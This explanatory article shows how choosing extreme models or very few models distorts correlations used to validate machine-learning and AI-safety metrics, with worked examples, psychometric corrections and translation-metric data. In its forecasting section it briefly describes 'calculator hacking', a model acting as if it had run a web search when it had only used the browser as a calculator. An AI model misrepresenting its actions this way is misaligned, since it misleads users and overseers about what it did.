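# How extreme-group selection and small samples inflate validity claims for machine-learning metrics

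## What it means to say that a metric predicts something

Machine-learning researchers use metrics to stand in for outcomes that are slow, expensive or dangerous to observe. A benchmark score may stand in for usefulness at work, and the rate of bad answers in a staged test may stand in for a model's behavior after public release. To justify a new metric, its developers usually run it on a handful of models and show that the scores correlate with the outcome. That correlation can come out too high because the developers picked models from opposite extremes, or because they tested so few models that much of the correlation is due to chance.

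A typical claim is that a score "correlates at 0.9 with misbehaviour across ten models." A reader cannot tell from this which models the developers tested, or how many of the ten are independent of one another, since several may be versions of one product. "Misbehaviour" might mean complaints from real customers or failures in staged scenarios. The claim also omits which future decisions the score is meant to inform, and choosing between two close rivals next year is much harder than spotting the worst model in today's line-up.

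The *metric* is the score that someone claims is predictive, such as a benchmark score or a reading taken from a model's internal activity. The *criterion* is the outcome that the metric should predict, and researchers have to measure it separately. A *unit* is one data point in the validation, which may be a model, a transcript or a trained component, depending on the claim. The *target population* is the set of units that people will use the metric to make decisions about. The *validity coefficient* is the correlation between the metric and the criterion.

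The target population is usually hard to sample because it tends to include models that do not exist yet. *Effect Sizes and Artifacts*, a textbook chapter on statistics, distinguishes the correlation in the target population from the correlation a study would converge on if researchers repeated it indefinitely. Repetition removes chance error, but it does not remove differences between the population the study samples and the target population, which can be large. For example, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and safety across its original 21 models, and +0.07 across 19 new ones.

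A published correlation illustrates the four questions. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) gave 15 models from four companies prompts from WildChat, a public collection of old ChatGPT conversations. A judge (a language model that scores other models' outputs) then counted how often each model's answers had something wrong with them. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that puts models through invented scenarios, and the two rankings of those eleven correlated at 0.973.

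The eleven models were those that appeared in both charts, and they came from four companies at most. Where the Petri chart had no labels, the authors inferred the names from release dates. The criterion was a second test, so the result measures agreement between two tests and does not establish how well either one forecasts harm in use. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that both methods may be tracking general good conduct, in which case the agreement is weaker evidence about the rare, serious failures that Petri targets. An outside auditor would most want to apply the score to the next model released, which was not among the eleven.

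### Three ways to compute a correlation

Suppose five models each have a risk score from 0 to 100, and someone later counts how many of every 100 real conversations with each model contain misbehaviour. The numbers are invented.

| Model | Risk score | Misbehaviour per 100 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 20 | 1 |
| C | 30 | 4 |
| D | 40 | 5 |
| E | 50 | 18 |

*Pearson's* correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line. To calculate it, we multiply each model's distance from the average score by its distance from the average rate, add up the products, and divide the sum by the largest total that the two spreads would allow. The result always lies between −1 and 1. Here it is 360 divided by about 436, or 0.83. The correlation here depends heavily on model E. If E's rate were 6 instead of 18, E would still be the worst model, but the correlation would rise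 to 0.91 because the points would lie closer to a line.

*Spearman's* correlation applies the same calculation to ranks. Only models A and B are in the wrong order, so the coefficient is 0.9 whether E's rate is 6 or 18. *Kendall's* correlation compares the models two at a time. Five models make ten pairs. Nine pairs have the same order on both measures and one is reversed, so the coefficient is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8.

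The same data set has therefore given correlations of 0.83, 0.9 and 0.8, so "a correlation of 0.9" is ambiguous unless the paper names the coefficient. Kendall's is the easiest to interpret because it comes directly from counting pairs. Sheahan and Carroll report that two tests ranked 53 of their 55 pairs of models in the same order, which makes Kendall's coefficient about 0.93. Their Spearman coefficient of 0.973 is what eleven models give when one model moves two places between the two rankings.

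Rank correlations suit metrics that people use to pick models, because the order is what matters. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) uses Spearman's coefficient for this reason in testing whether commonsense benchmarks predict performance on eight other language tasks across 23 models. Ranks discard magnitudes, so *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which ranks eight models by how far they misbehave, also reports a measure of how much the magnitudes vary. Ranks are also coarse in small samples. With eight models, swapping two neighbours lowers Spearman's coefficient from 1 to 0.976, and no value in between is possible.

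### Correlation, slope and prediction error

Because a correlation has no units, it is easy to compare across studies but can't give a forecast on its own. For that, an analyst needs a line. The best-fitting line through the five invented points predicts that the misbehaviour rate per 100 conversations is 0.36 times the risk score, minus 4.8. The *slope*, 0.36, is the predicted increase in that rate for each additional point of risk score. The *prediction error* is the distance between the predicted rate and the actual one. This error averages 3.2 conversations per 100, which is large when the average rate is 6, and for model A the line predicts a rate below zero.

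Dividing every misbehaviour rate by ten would leave all three correlations unchanged but shrink the slope and the average miss tenfold, so the correlation alone is not enough to calculate either. Someone choosing the safer of two models may need only their order. But a company with a rule such as "release only if fewer than 3 conversations in 100 go wrong" needs the fitted line and its typical error, which a correlation of 0.83 does not provide.

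In real forecasts too, a near-proportional slope or a high correlation does not guarantee small errors. When Sheahan and Carroll compared misbehaviour rates on WildChat prompts with rates in actual ChatGPT traffic, the fitted slope was 1.2, close to proportional, but the Pearson correlation was only 0.65, and they needed a margin of about elevenfold in either direction to cover 95% of the forecasts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports a much higher correlation, 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, achieved by using the new model to replay recent private conversations. Its forecasts were still off by a factor of 1.75 on average. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and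 the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

The 0.91 and 0.65 figures also do not by themselves show that a method can tell a worse model from a better one. Each of the 60 data points in Williams and colleagues pairs a misbehaviour category with one of three model releases, so a high correlation across them is good evidence that the method can separate common kinds of misbehaviour from rare ones. Sheahan and Carroll tested the comparison between models for WildChat by ranking the models within each category, and the average rank correlation was 0.57.

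### Why 10,000 answers can be ten data points

If ten models answer 1,000 questions each, a study has 10,000 answers but only ten data points for testing whether models with higher scores misbehave more. One model's answers all come from the same training, so they are repeated measurements of one thing. Another thousand questions per model would make each data point more precise but would not add an eleventh. Similarly, a university that tests whether an entrance exam predicts grades using ten students would still have a sample of ten if it made the exam longer.

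*Pseudoreplication* is the mistake of counting repeated measurements of one unit as separate units. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, argues that model rankings must treat each model as one cluster of answers, which makes a panel of 11 to 20 models a small sample. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, advises researchers to fix the unit of analysis before the experiment and to average within each cluster when the claim is about clusters. With ten units, the uncertainty around a correlation of 0.9 stays large no matter how many questions go into each score.

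The right unit depends on the claim and need not be a model. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tests an alarm meant to go off while a model is still in training. Its units are checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, and it tests the alarm on 468 held-out checkpoints. For a monitor that flags suspicious conversations, the natural unit is a transcript. A study may need several definitions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), on models that turn broadly harmful after narrow training, defines the unit for each measurement. In one case the unit is a test prompt together with all its repeats, so 195 rows of data make up 75 units.

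### Reliability

The extra questions increase what psychometrics, the science of psychological and educational testing, calls *reliability*, which is how far repeated measurements of the same units agree. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the classical theory, in which every observed score is a true score plus an error, and reliability is the true scores' share of the total variance.

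Suppose a set of models fail about 30% of questions, and their true failure rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. On a test of 100 questions, the random choice of questions adds an error of about 4.6 points to each score. Reliability is then 25/(25 + 21), or 0.54, so nearly half of the variation in scores is noise. On 1,000 questions, the error falls to about 1.4 points and reliability rises to 0.92. *Criterion validity*, an entry in FORRT's online glossary of research terms, notes that an unreliable metric or criterion usually weakens the correlation between them. A longer test is therefore often worthwhile, but it makes the ten models' scores more precise without adding more models.

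The choice of questions is only one source of error. Lin separates three checks for language models: rerunning the same prompt, rewording it without changing its meaning, and changing the technical settings or model version. All three are still needed when the temperature (the control for randomness in a model's output) is set to zero, because answers can still vary between runs and with changes to the wording, other settings or version.

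A highly reliable metric can still measure the wrong thing. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) gives the example of judges who score an AI agent's dealings with simulated customers. If the simulated customers behave unlike real ones, the scores will be a poor guide to how the agent treats real people, even if the judges agree perfectly.

### Criterion validity, and why psychologists got there first

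*Criterion validity* is the degree to which a score corresponds to an outside criterion, and the usual evidence for it is the validity coefficient. Validity once meant little more than this. Bandalos (2018), in *Validity*, quotes the psychologist J. P. Guilford, who wrote in 1946 that "a test is valid for anything with which it correlates." Later theorists considered this definition too broad. The modern view, which Peh and colleagues summarise, treats validity as a property of a particular interpretation and use of the scores. On this view, a metric cannot be valid in general. For example, it can be valid for identifying the worst of twenty models but useless for choosing between the best two.

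The older literature also split criterion validity by timing. Evidence is *predictive* when the criterion comes later, as with admission-test scores and the college grades that follow, and *concurrent* when researchers collect both at once. Most correlations that machine-learning papers call predictive are concurrent, because the authors ran both tests on models that already existed. Williams and colleagues came closer to prediction in the strict sense with their GPT-5.4 forecasts, which they froze before looking at the production data used to check them, although they had updated their method after the model's release.

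Psychologists learned early that the criterion can be the weak part of a validity claim. Bandalos recounts how the psychologist Jenkins helped the US Navy develop tests for selecting combat pilots in the Second World War. Flying skill was easy to score objectively. Judgement and emotional adjustment arguably mattered as much, but they were hard to measure and so tended to be left out of the criterion. Jenkins warned that investigators would accept a convenient measure and find out too late that it captured an unimportant part of the job.

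In AI safety, the convenient criterion is often another benchmark. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks for the same concept often rank models quite differently. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) correlated pairs of alignment evaluations across a small set of models. The average correlation was 0.107, which is higher than chance would produce but still very low. A new metric could correlate well with one of these evaluations and hardly at all with another, so "predicts misalignment" means little until researchers name the criterion.

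Psychologists also learned early that a validity coefficient depends on who is in the sample, which they could not freely choose. A college can compare test scores with grades only for the students it admitted, and an employer who hires on a test never sees how the rejected candidates would have worked. The people in the validation study are therefore a selected group, usually with a narrower spread of scores than the applicants the institution will test. The problem is so familiar that the *Assessment Glossary* of the US National Council on Measurement in Education has entries for this loss of spread and for validity coefficients adjusted to offset it. Developers who validate an AI metric, by contrast, can test any model they can get access to, weak or strong. They therefore largely choose the spread of their sample, and that choice can raise a correlation as easily as lower it.

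## How the choice of models raises or lowers a correlation

Suppose two teams test the same risk score. One team uses only the newest models from the leading companies, which score within a few points of each other, while the other mixes new models with ones from three years ago. In both samples, each extra point of risk score goes with the same rise in misbehaviour, and predictions of misbehaviour from the score are off by the same amount on average. The team with the mixed sample will report a higher correlation because its models' risk scores vary more.

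Statisticians describe the difference with a ratio, u, the metric's standard deviation in the sample divided by its standard deviation in the target population. The sample shows *range restriction* if u is below 1 and *range enhancement* if u is above 1. The textbook chapter *Direct Selection* gives the example of Mensa, which admits people for their high IQs. If members' IQs had a standard deviation of 5, compared with 15 in the general population, u would be 0.33.

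### From spread to correlation

The effect of u follows from assuming that a straight line relates the metric to the criterion and that the scatter around that line is equally wide at every score. If both variables are measured in target-population standard deviations, each has a variance of 1 and the slope of the line equals the correlation, r. The line then accounts for r² of the criterion's variance, and the scatter for the remaining 1 − r².

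Now choose models by their metric scores alone. The metric's standard deviation becomes u, but the line and the scatter around it stay as they were. In the sample, the line therefore accounts for a variance of u²r², out of a total of u²r² + 1 − r². The sample correlation, r′, is the square root of the line's share:

r′ = u r / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

The formula is easier to use by hand when written in terms of r/√(1 − r²), the ratio of the spread that the line accounts for to the scatter around it. Selecting on the metric multiplies this ratio by u.

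A metric with normally distributed scores and a true correlation of 0.50 has a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.58. If a developer keeps only the models in the top and bottom quarters, the spread of scores grows by a factor u. For two equal tails of a normal curve, u² = 1 + zh/p, where z is the cut-off, h is the height of the curve at the cut-off and p is the share of models in each tail. For quarters, u² = 1 + (0.674 × 0.318)/0.25 = 1.86, so u is 1.36. This raises the signal-to-noise ratio to 0.79 and the correlation to 0.62. Keeping only the top and bottom 5% more than doubles the original spread and raises the correlation to 0.77. Testing only the top fifth reduces the spread to less than half the original and lowers the correlation to 0.26.

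| Models kept | u | True correlation 0.30 | True correlation 0.50 | True correlation 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Top and bottom thirds | 1.21 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Top and bottom quarters | 1.36 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Top and bottom 5% | 2.10 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Top fifth only | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.53 |

The metric is equally accurate in every row. In the 0.50 column, the typical prediction error is always 0.87 of the criterion's standard deviation in the target population, but the share of variance explained ranges from 7% in the top fifth to 59% in the outermost tails. The bottom row applies to anyone choosing among the best current models, whichever row the published correlation came from. Researchers who validate machine-translation metrics have had the same problem when a few very poor systems widened the range.

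### What extreme groups are good for

An *extreme-group design* keeps only units from the top and bottom of a distribution. For example, one team of psychologists gave a large group of people a questionnaire about anger while driving and kept the highest and lowest quarters for further study. The design has had a mixed reputation. In *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach* (2005), Preacher, Rucker and colleagues quote the statistician Wherry, who called it "a favorite dodge of lazy researchers." They also found examples of it in many leading psychology journals from the preceding five years.

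Extreme-group selection can legitimately save money when the criterion is much more expensive to measure than the metric. For example, a team might score 100 checkpoints from training runs on a benchmark in an afternoon, but have to pay people to read hundreds of transcripts per checkpoint to measure the criterion. If the team can afford to measure the criterion for only some checkpoints, those with the highest and lowest benchmark scores are the most informative about whether any relation exists.

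*The use of extreme groups* (Feldt, 1961) gives the best cut-offs for comparing the average criterion value in a high-scoring group with that in a low-scoring one. More extreme cut-offs widen the difference between the groups but leave fewer units in each. For normally distributed scores, the best compromise is to keep between 25% and 27% of the units in each tail, and this hardly depends on how strongly the scores are related to the criterion. Other statisticians had reached the same figure earlier, and it became known as the 27 per cent rule.

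When the relation is weak, comparing the 27 highest of 100 checkpoints with the 27 lowest is about as powerful as computing a correlation across 81 checkpoints picked at random. Splitting all 100 down the middle and comparing the halves is only as powerful as a correlation across about 64 random checkpoints, and comparing the top five with the bottom five is equivalent to about 43. Keeping the actual scores instead of labelling the groups "high" and "low" increases power further, so that a correlation across the same 54 checkpoints is about as powerful as one across 95 random ones. Preacher and colleagues' main practical recommendation is that researchers who select extreme groups should not then reduce the scores to two categories.

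They also checked the gain in power by simulation. They generated 10,000 samples for each combination of true correlation (0.1, 0.3 or 0.5), sample size (six values from 24 to 480) and design (no selection, outer thirds or outer quarters). At any sample size, the relation was detected more often with more extreme selection, and the gain was largest in small samples. With 24 units and a true correlation of 0.3, the theoretical chance of a statistically significant result is roughly 0.4 without selection and 0.6 with the outer quarters.

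That comparison holds the number of criterion measurements fixed. A team that has already measured the criterion for every model saves no measurement work by deleting the middle half, and usually loses statistical power. Preacher and colleagues call this deletion *post hoc subgrouping* and advise strongly against it.

The design's other advantage is that selecting models by their metric scores does not bias the slope when the relationship is a straight line. If each extra point of risk score goes with 0.20 more bad conversations per 100 in the target population, the outer quarters will also give a slope of 0.20 on average, with less chance error than the same number of unselected models. *Extreme Groups Designs* (Preacher, 2015) says the covariance is also unbiased. This cannot be right, because the covariance is the slope multiplied by the metric's variance, and selection has increased that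 variance.

Selecting extreme groups does inflate the correlation. In a further simulation, Preacher and colleagues generated 51,000 data sets of 1,000 units each, with true correlations from 0 to 1, and compared the results with and without selection. The inflation was greatest for true correlations around 0.5 and small near 0 and 1. They concluded that the design can establish whether a relation exists and its direction, but not its strength. Feldt had said much the same in 1961, and had predicted that people would use the method to "exaggerate the importance of trivial results."

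### Why extreme scores look more reliable

Some researchers defend extreme groups by arguing that middling scores are mostly noise. Preacher and colleagues tested this idea on a mathematical model of a 15-item questionnaire. Reliability was 0.81 across the whole population, 0.42 within the middle half and 0.35 within either outer quarter, so extreme scores were, if anything, less reliable than middling ones. Pooling the two outer quarters raised reliability to 0.88 because combining two distant groups added a great deal of true variance, but it didn't make individual scores appreciably more accurate.

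The same thing would happen with a benchmark. Two versions of the earlier 100-question test would correlate at 0.54 across all models, which is the test's reliability. They would correlate at 0.66 across only the models that the first version placed in the top or bottom quarter. The increase comes from the selection of models, so a developer who reported 0.66 would overstate the test's reliability across all models.

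Noise also affects which models end up in the extreme groups. Preacher and colleagues simulated 1,000 units measured twice, with a correlation of 0.80 between the two measurements. Of the 250 units in the bottom quarter the first time, only 172 were there the second time. A team that picks its best and worst models from a single noisy run is partly selecting for good and bad luck, and new scores for the same models will be closer to the middle.

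### The missing middle

An extreme-group design gives no information about the models it leaves out, so the researcher has to assume that the line joining the two ends also fits the middle. In an invented example, eight models have risk scores of 1 to 8 and misbehaviour rates, in the same order, of 1, 2, 5, 4, 5, 4, 7 and 8 per 100 conversations. A team that tests only the two lowest-scoring and two highest-scoring models finds a perfect correlation of 1. Testing only the four middle models would give a correlation of −0.45.

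Feldt recommended the extreme-groups design only where there was strong reason to expect a straight-line relationship. That expectation is hard to justify for a new metric, whose behaviour nobody has yet studied. An easy compromise is to oversample the ends of the score range but keep some models from the middle. This preserves much of the gain in power and allows a check for curvature, although the raw correlation will still be too high. If the team also records what share of each score band it tested, it can weight each model by the inverse of that share to estimate the correlation in the whole pool without assuming a straight line.

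### Selecting on the criterion

The psychologist Alfred Binet published an early extreme-group study in 1900. From a class of 32 children, he took the five he considered most intelligent and the six he considered least intelligent, and gave them a battery of tests that included reaction time, memory for digits and counting. In a large population with normally distributed scores, keeping only similar shares from the top and bottom would raise a true correlation of 0.50 to about 0.67. The tests were the metrics Binet was investigating, and he had chosen the children by the criterion, presumed intelligence.

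In many machine-learning validations, developers gather some models with a reputation for behaving well and others with a reputation for behaving badly, then check whether a new score separates the two groups. Some researchers go further and create the difference themselves by using model organisms, which are models deliberately trained or prompted to misbehave.

The correlation changes in much the same way when models are selected on the criterion instead of the risk score. If the joint distribution is normal, the formula still works, with u now measuring the spread of the criterion. But selecting on the criterion also makes the fitted line too steep. Consider models with risk scores slightly above average. Most of them misbehave at middling rates, so a team that keeps only the best-behaved and worst-behaved quarters will drop them. Those that remain come disproportionately from the worst-behaved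 quarter, which makes slightly raised scores look more dangerous than they are. Similarly, slightly low scores look safer than they are, because the models that remain come disproportionately from the best-behaved quarter.

Selecting on the criterion multiplies the slope by u²/(1 + r²(u² − 1)). If the true correlation is 0.50 and the sample contains only the outer quarters of the criterion, the multiplier is 1.53, so a true slope of 0.20 bad conversations per 100 for each risk point becomes 0.31. With the outer 5%, it becomes 0.48. A company that used the 0.48 slope to forecast results for a new model scoring 10 points above average would expect 4.8 extra bad conversations per 100 instead of the correct 2. Collecting more models from the same extremes would make the company more confident in the slope without correcting the error.

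Restricting the range of the criterion flattens the slope for predicting the criterion from the metric. Companies try not to release models that misbehave badly, so a sample of released models may contain only the best-behaved of the models they have trained. If the sample were the best-behaved fifth, the slope would fall from 0.20 to about 0.05, and a useful warning score could look nearly worthless. Selection on the criterion preserves the slope for predicting the metric from the criterion, but nobody needs that slope for a forecast.

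### Thorndike's correction

Anyone who knows u can run the formula backwards and estimate the correlation in the target population. Karl Pearson published the method in 1903. Psychologists usually call it Thorndike's Case II, after R. L. Thorndike, whose 1949 treatment sorted corrections by the kind of selection involved:

r = (r′/u) / √(1 + r′²(1/u² − 1))

This is the same as dividing the sample's signal-to-noise ratio by u. In the top fifth, the correlation of 0.26 corresponds to a ratio of 0.27. Dividing that by 0.47 recovers the original ratio of 0.58, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.50. For the outer quarters, dividing the ratio of 0.79 by 1.36 also gives 0.58.

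*Direct Selection* tests the correction on data from 668 people who took both the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests. Across the full sample the correlation is 0.66. Among people who scored above 1200 on the SAT it is only 0.43, with u at 0.51. The correction raises 0.43 to 0.68, very close to the full-sample figure. (Readers who copy the formula from the chapter should know that it prints 1/u where 1/u² belongs. The software behind the worked example uses the square.)

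Researchers have mostly used the correction to raise correlations. Preacher and colleagues point out that it can just as well lower a correlation that extreme groups have inflated, but they had not seen a recent study that did so. *Correction for Range Restriction* (Carretta and Ree, 2021), a US Air Force report built around 20 invented scenarios, includes an example. A student surveys 253 employees about their supervisors, keeps the top and bottom 20% on a measure of agreeableness, and finds a correlation of 0.53 between agreeableness and the quality of the working relationship. The correction lowers this to 0.27.

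The scenario is a warning about the correction, because 0.27 is lower than the design alone would suggest. Keeping the outer fifths of a normal distribution gives a u of 1.48, which would lower 0.53 only to 0.39. Lowering it to 0.27 requires a u of about 2.2. Carretta and Ree give no standard deviations, but they compare the student's sample with a "normative population" rather than with the 253 employees. This choice of reference group could account for the gap.

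Correcting for range restriction does not make a small study more conclusive, because it widens the confidence interval as well as raising the estimate. Suppose a team finds a correlation of 0.26 in 20 models from the top fifth, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.21 to 0.63. The correction raises the estimate to 0.50 and widens the interval to between −0.41 and 0.87. If the original interval includes zero, the corrected one will too. Carretta and Ree overlook this in another scenario, where a test of 29 shipping clerks yields a nonsignificant correlation and they expect the corrected figure to show that the test is predictive.

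### When the correction gives the wrong answer

Case II assumes that someone selected the units by their metric scores. Developers more often choose models by capability, release date, price or ease of access. This is *indirect selection*, and it changes the metric's spread only to the extent that the metric correlates with the basis for the choice. If developers keep the top and bottom quarters on capability, a metric that correlates at 0.8 with capability has a u of 1.24, while one that correlates at 0.2 has a u of 1.02.

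Indirect selection can shift a correlation by more than u implies, so a u close to 1 does not guarantee that there is little to correct. The companion chapter *Indirect Selection* simulates a metric and a criterion that correlate at 0.50 with each other and at 0.80 with a third variable. Keeping only units more than one standard deviation from the average on the third variable, in either direction, raises the correlation to 0.74. Keeping all units above a point half a standard deviation below the average lowers it to 0.25. Applying Case II to these samples would give 0.62, which is still too high, and 0.30, which is still too low, because selection has also altered the criterion directly.

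If the third variable is capability, the example's settings imply that the metric and the criterion correlate at −0.39 among equally capable models. A team that compared very weak models with very strong ones would report a correlation of 0.74, even though the correlation is negative whenever capability is held constant.

Separate corrections exist for indirect selection, the best known being Thorndike's Case III, but they need data on the variable that drove the choice. Le and Schmidt (2006) warn that using the wrong model of selection biases the results. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023) note in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* that indirect selection leaves the slope unchanged only if the metric contains no measurement error.

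Case II also cannot correct a correlation that selection has turned negative, because it never changes the sign. Carretta and Ree retell an example that Thorndike reported from the Second World War. The US Army Air Corps let 1,036 men start pilot training whatever their scores on its aptitude tests. Across the whole group, every test correlated positively with training success. When Thorndike analyzed only the men who would have met the entry standards in force at the end of the war, some of the correlations were no longer significant, and one was negative.

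Curvature is a problem even when selection is direct, because the correction extends a line fitted to one part of the range into parts with few or no data. Greener and Osburn (1979), in *An empirical study of the accuracy of corrections for restriction in range*, found the correction very sensitive to moderate departures from a straight line but fairly robust to uneven scatter. It always improved the estimate when the true correlation was between 0.60 and 0.80, but never when it was between 0.10 and 0.25. *An Improved Correction for Range Restricted Correlations Under Extreme, Monotonic Quadratic Nonlinearity* (2016) reports that the corrected correlation can be off by as much as 0.2 when the relation is strongly curved and the scatter is uneven. However, Gross (1982), in *Relaxing the Assumptions Underlying Corrections for Restriction of Range*, proved that the formula can hold for some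 curved relations with uneven scatter.

Tests on real data give conflicting results about how well corrections for range restriction work when their assumptions are violated. Carretta and Ree cite a study of 147,288 US Navy enlistment scores in which the researchers imposed selection of varying severity. Every corrected correlation was closer to the true value than the uncorrected one, even though the data violated the assumptions. Johnson, Deary and Bouchard (2017), in *Have standard formulas correcting correlations for range restriction been adequately tested?*, examined a harder case. They used a representative group of 1,208 Scottish children, some of whom took part in research again at age 77, and tried to recover the full group's correlations from those who returned. Neither the direct nor the indirect correction did this well. Johnson and colleagues attribute the failure to small departures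 from a normal distribution that would not usually cause concern. They got very similar results with 42 ability tests from a study of twins.

Misbehaviour rates are probably much further from a normal distribution. Many models will have rates close to zero, which flattens the line and reduces the scatter at the safe end, while a few bad models will be spread out at the other end. A correction that assumes a straight line and even scatter may still move the correlation in the right direction, but the result won't be accurate to two decimal places.

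### The dispute over corrections in hiring

All of these corrections depend on the spread in the target population, which researchers often have to guess. Industrial psychologists have been arguing about the consequences of such guesses since 2022. For decades they had corrected the validity of hiring tests upwards because employers see the performance only of the people they hire. A widely cited 1998 summary put the validity of cognitive ability tests at 0.51. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues concluded that the best estimate is 0.31.

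The problem with the 0.51 lies in its correction for range restriction. The average observed correlation was 0.28, and correcting for unreliable performance ratings raised it to 0.36. The correction for range restriction then added another 42%, bringing it to 0.51. This correction assumed that the test scores of people in a given job had only 67% of the spread found among applicants. No applicant data existed, so the original analyst had pooled employees from many different jobs and treated them as the applicants for each one.

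Sackett and colleagues argue that such heavy restriction is implausible. About 80% of the studies tested people who already had the job, and none of the employers had used the test to hire them, so any restriction was indirect. If the employers' actual selection method correlated at 0.50 or less with the test, and they hired more than one applicant in ten, the spread of employees' scores would be at least 90% of the applicants' spread. It would fall to 67% only if the correlation were 0.80 or more. In a later set of 264 studies with the same test, the figure was 94%.

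Other corrections rested on weaker evidence. Some researchers estimated the restriction from hiring rates, assuming that employers had selected on the test alone. Sackett and colleagues checked that assumption against data from 174 American colleges, which on average offered places to 62% of applicants. If admission had depended only on the SAT, the spread of applicants' scores would have been 1.54 times that of enrolled students' scores, but the actual ratio was 1.2. Another team had no data on earlier hiring and assumed that employers had taken 5% of applicants. Sackett and colleagues recommend leaving the correlation uncorrected when there is no sound estimate of the spread, because they prefer a result that may be slightly too low to one that may be far too high.

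Oh and colleagues object that this treats missing information as evidence that there is no restriction. They argue that the average u is around 0.70 for ability tests and above 0.90 for personality tests, so a blanket rule suits one much better than the other. They also cite older reviews in which studies of applicants and of existing employees gave similar correlations, which suggests similar restriction. They propose starting from national norms for job applicants and shrinking the spread to match a typical applicant pool, a reduction that Sackett estimated in 1994 to average about 10%. *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023), a second critique, disputes the same advice on studies of existing employees.

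In *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems*, Sackett and colleagues maintained that range restriction in such studies is often negligible, and questioned whether similar correlations show similar restriction. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, attributed overcorrection to using national norms instead of the recent spread among local applicants. The argument continues, and *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025), which Oh co-wrote, argued for continuing to use the tests.

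The critics are right that a spread may be restricted even when its size is unknown. But Sackett and colleagues have the stronger case on the 0.51 figure, because it relied on a guess about the spread that later data contradicted. Both sides accept the formula and would use it where the applicants' spread is known.

In hiring, leaving doubtful cases uncorrected is cautious because restriction makes the raw correlation too low. Machine-learning researchers should not simply borrow this rule, because picking models from opposite extremes makes the raw correlation too high. They also face a harder version of the missing-applicant problem, since the target population may consist of models that nobody has built. It is therefore more honest to report corrected correlations for a range of plausible spreads than a single corrected figure. If selection was on the metric and the relation is roughly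 linear, a correlation of 0.80 shrinks to 0.74 when the sample's spread on the metric is 1.2 times the target population's, to 0.66 at 1.5 times and to 0.55 at twice.

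## Whether the metric can separate close competitors

Researchers can quickly check whether a few extreme models are responsible for a result by deleting the models furthest from the rest and recalculating. Among the five invented models in the first section, model E misbehaved in 18 conversations per 100, while the others ranged from 1 to 5. Deleting E barely changes Pearson's correlation (from 0.83 to 0.85), but the slope falls from 0.36 to 0.12. The line fitted to all five models therefore makes the effect of a risk point look three times as large as it is among the other four.

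The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has run a yearly contest for translation metrics since 2007. The metrics score the output of competing translation systems, and the organisers compare each system's score with its average human rating. WMT first used Spearman's correlation, which heavily penalised metrics for swapping systems that were almost tied. In 2014 it changed to Pearson's, which penalises such swaps less but is very sensitive to outliers.

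### Two systems out of 22

In 2019 the WMT organisers reported that leading metrics correlated with human ratings at up to 0.9 across all systems, but much less among the best few. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) reanalysed the data, which covered 18 language pairs, typically with 10 to 15 systems each. Human raters had scored translations on a slider from 0 to 100, usually 1,500 to 2,500 times per system. The metrics included BLEU, a formula from 2002 that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a human one, and newer neural metrics such as ESIM and YiSi-1. YiSi-2, unusually, compared the translation with the original text instead of a human translation.

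Mathur and colleagues needed a rule for finding outliers that the outliers themselves could not distort. They measured each system's distance from the median human score, then multiplied the median of those distances by 1.483 to get the *median absolute deviation*. The multiplier makes this value match the standard deviation when scores are normally distributed. They discarded any system more than 2.5 median absolute deviations from the median score.

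For the five invented models, the median misbehaviour rate is 4 and the distances from it are 2, 3, 0, 1 and 14. The median distance is 2, which becomes 2.97 after scaling. E is 4.7 times that scaled distance from the median, so the rule discards it. E is only 1.7 ordinary standard deviations from the mean, because E inflates the standard deviation. With eight or fewer models, no model can be 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, however extreme its rate.

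The rule uses only the human scores. When a system has a high metric score and a low human score, the metric has made the kind of error that validation is meant to find, though the system may also look odd on a scatter plot.

Twelve of the 18 language pairs contained at least one outlier. The table gives Pearson correlations for three of these pairs, with and without the outliers.

| Metric | English–German, all 22 | Without 2 | English–Kazakh, all 11 | Without 2 | Gujarati–English, all 11 | Without 1 |
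|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| TER | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| chrF | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 | 0.34 | 0.69 | −0.57 | 0.82 |

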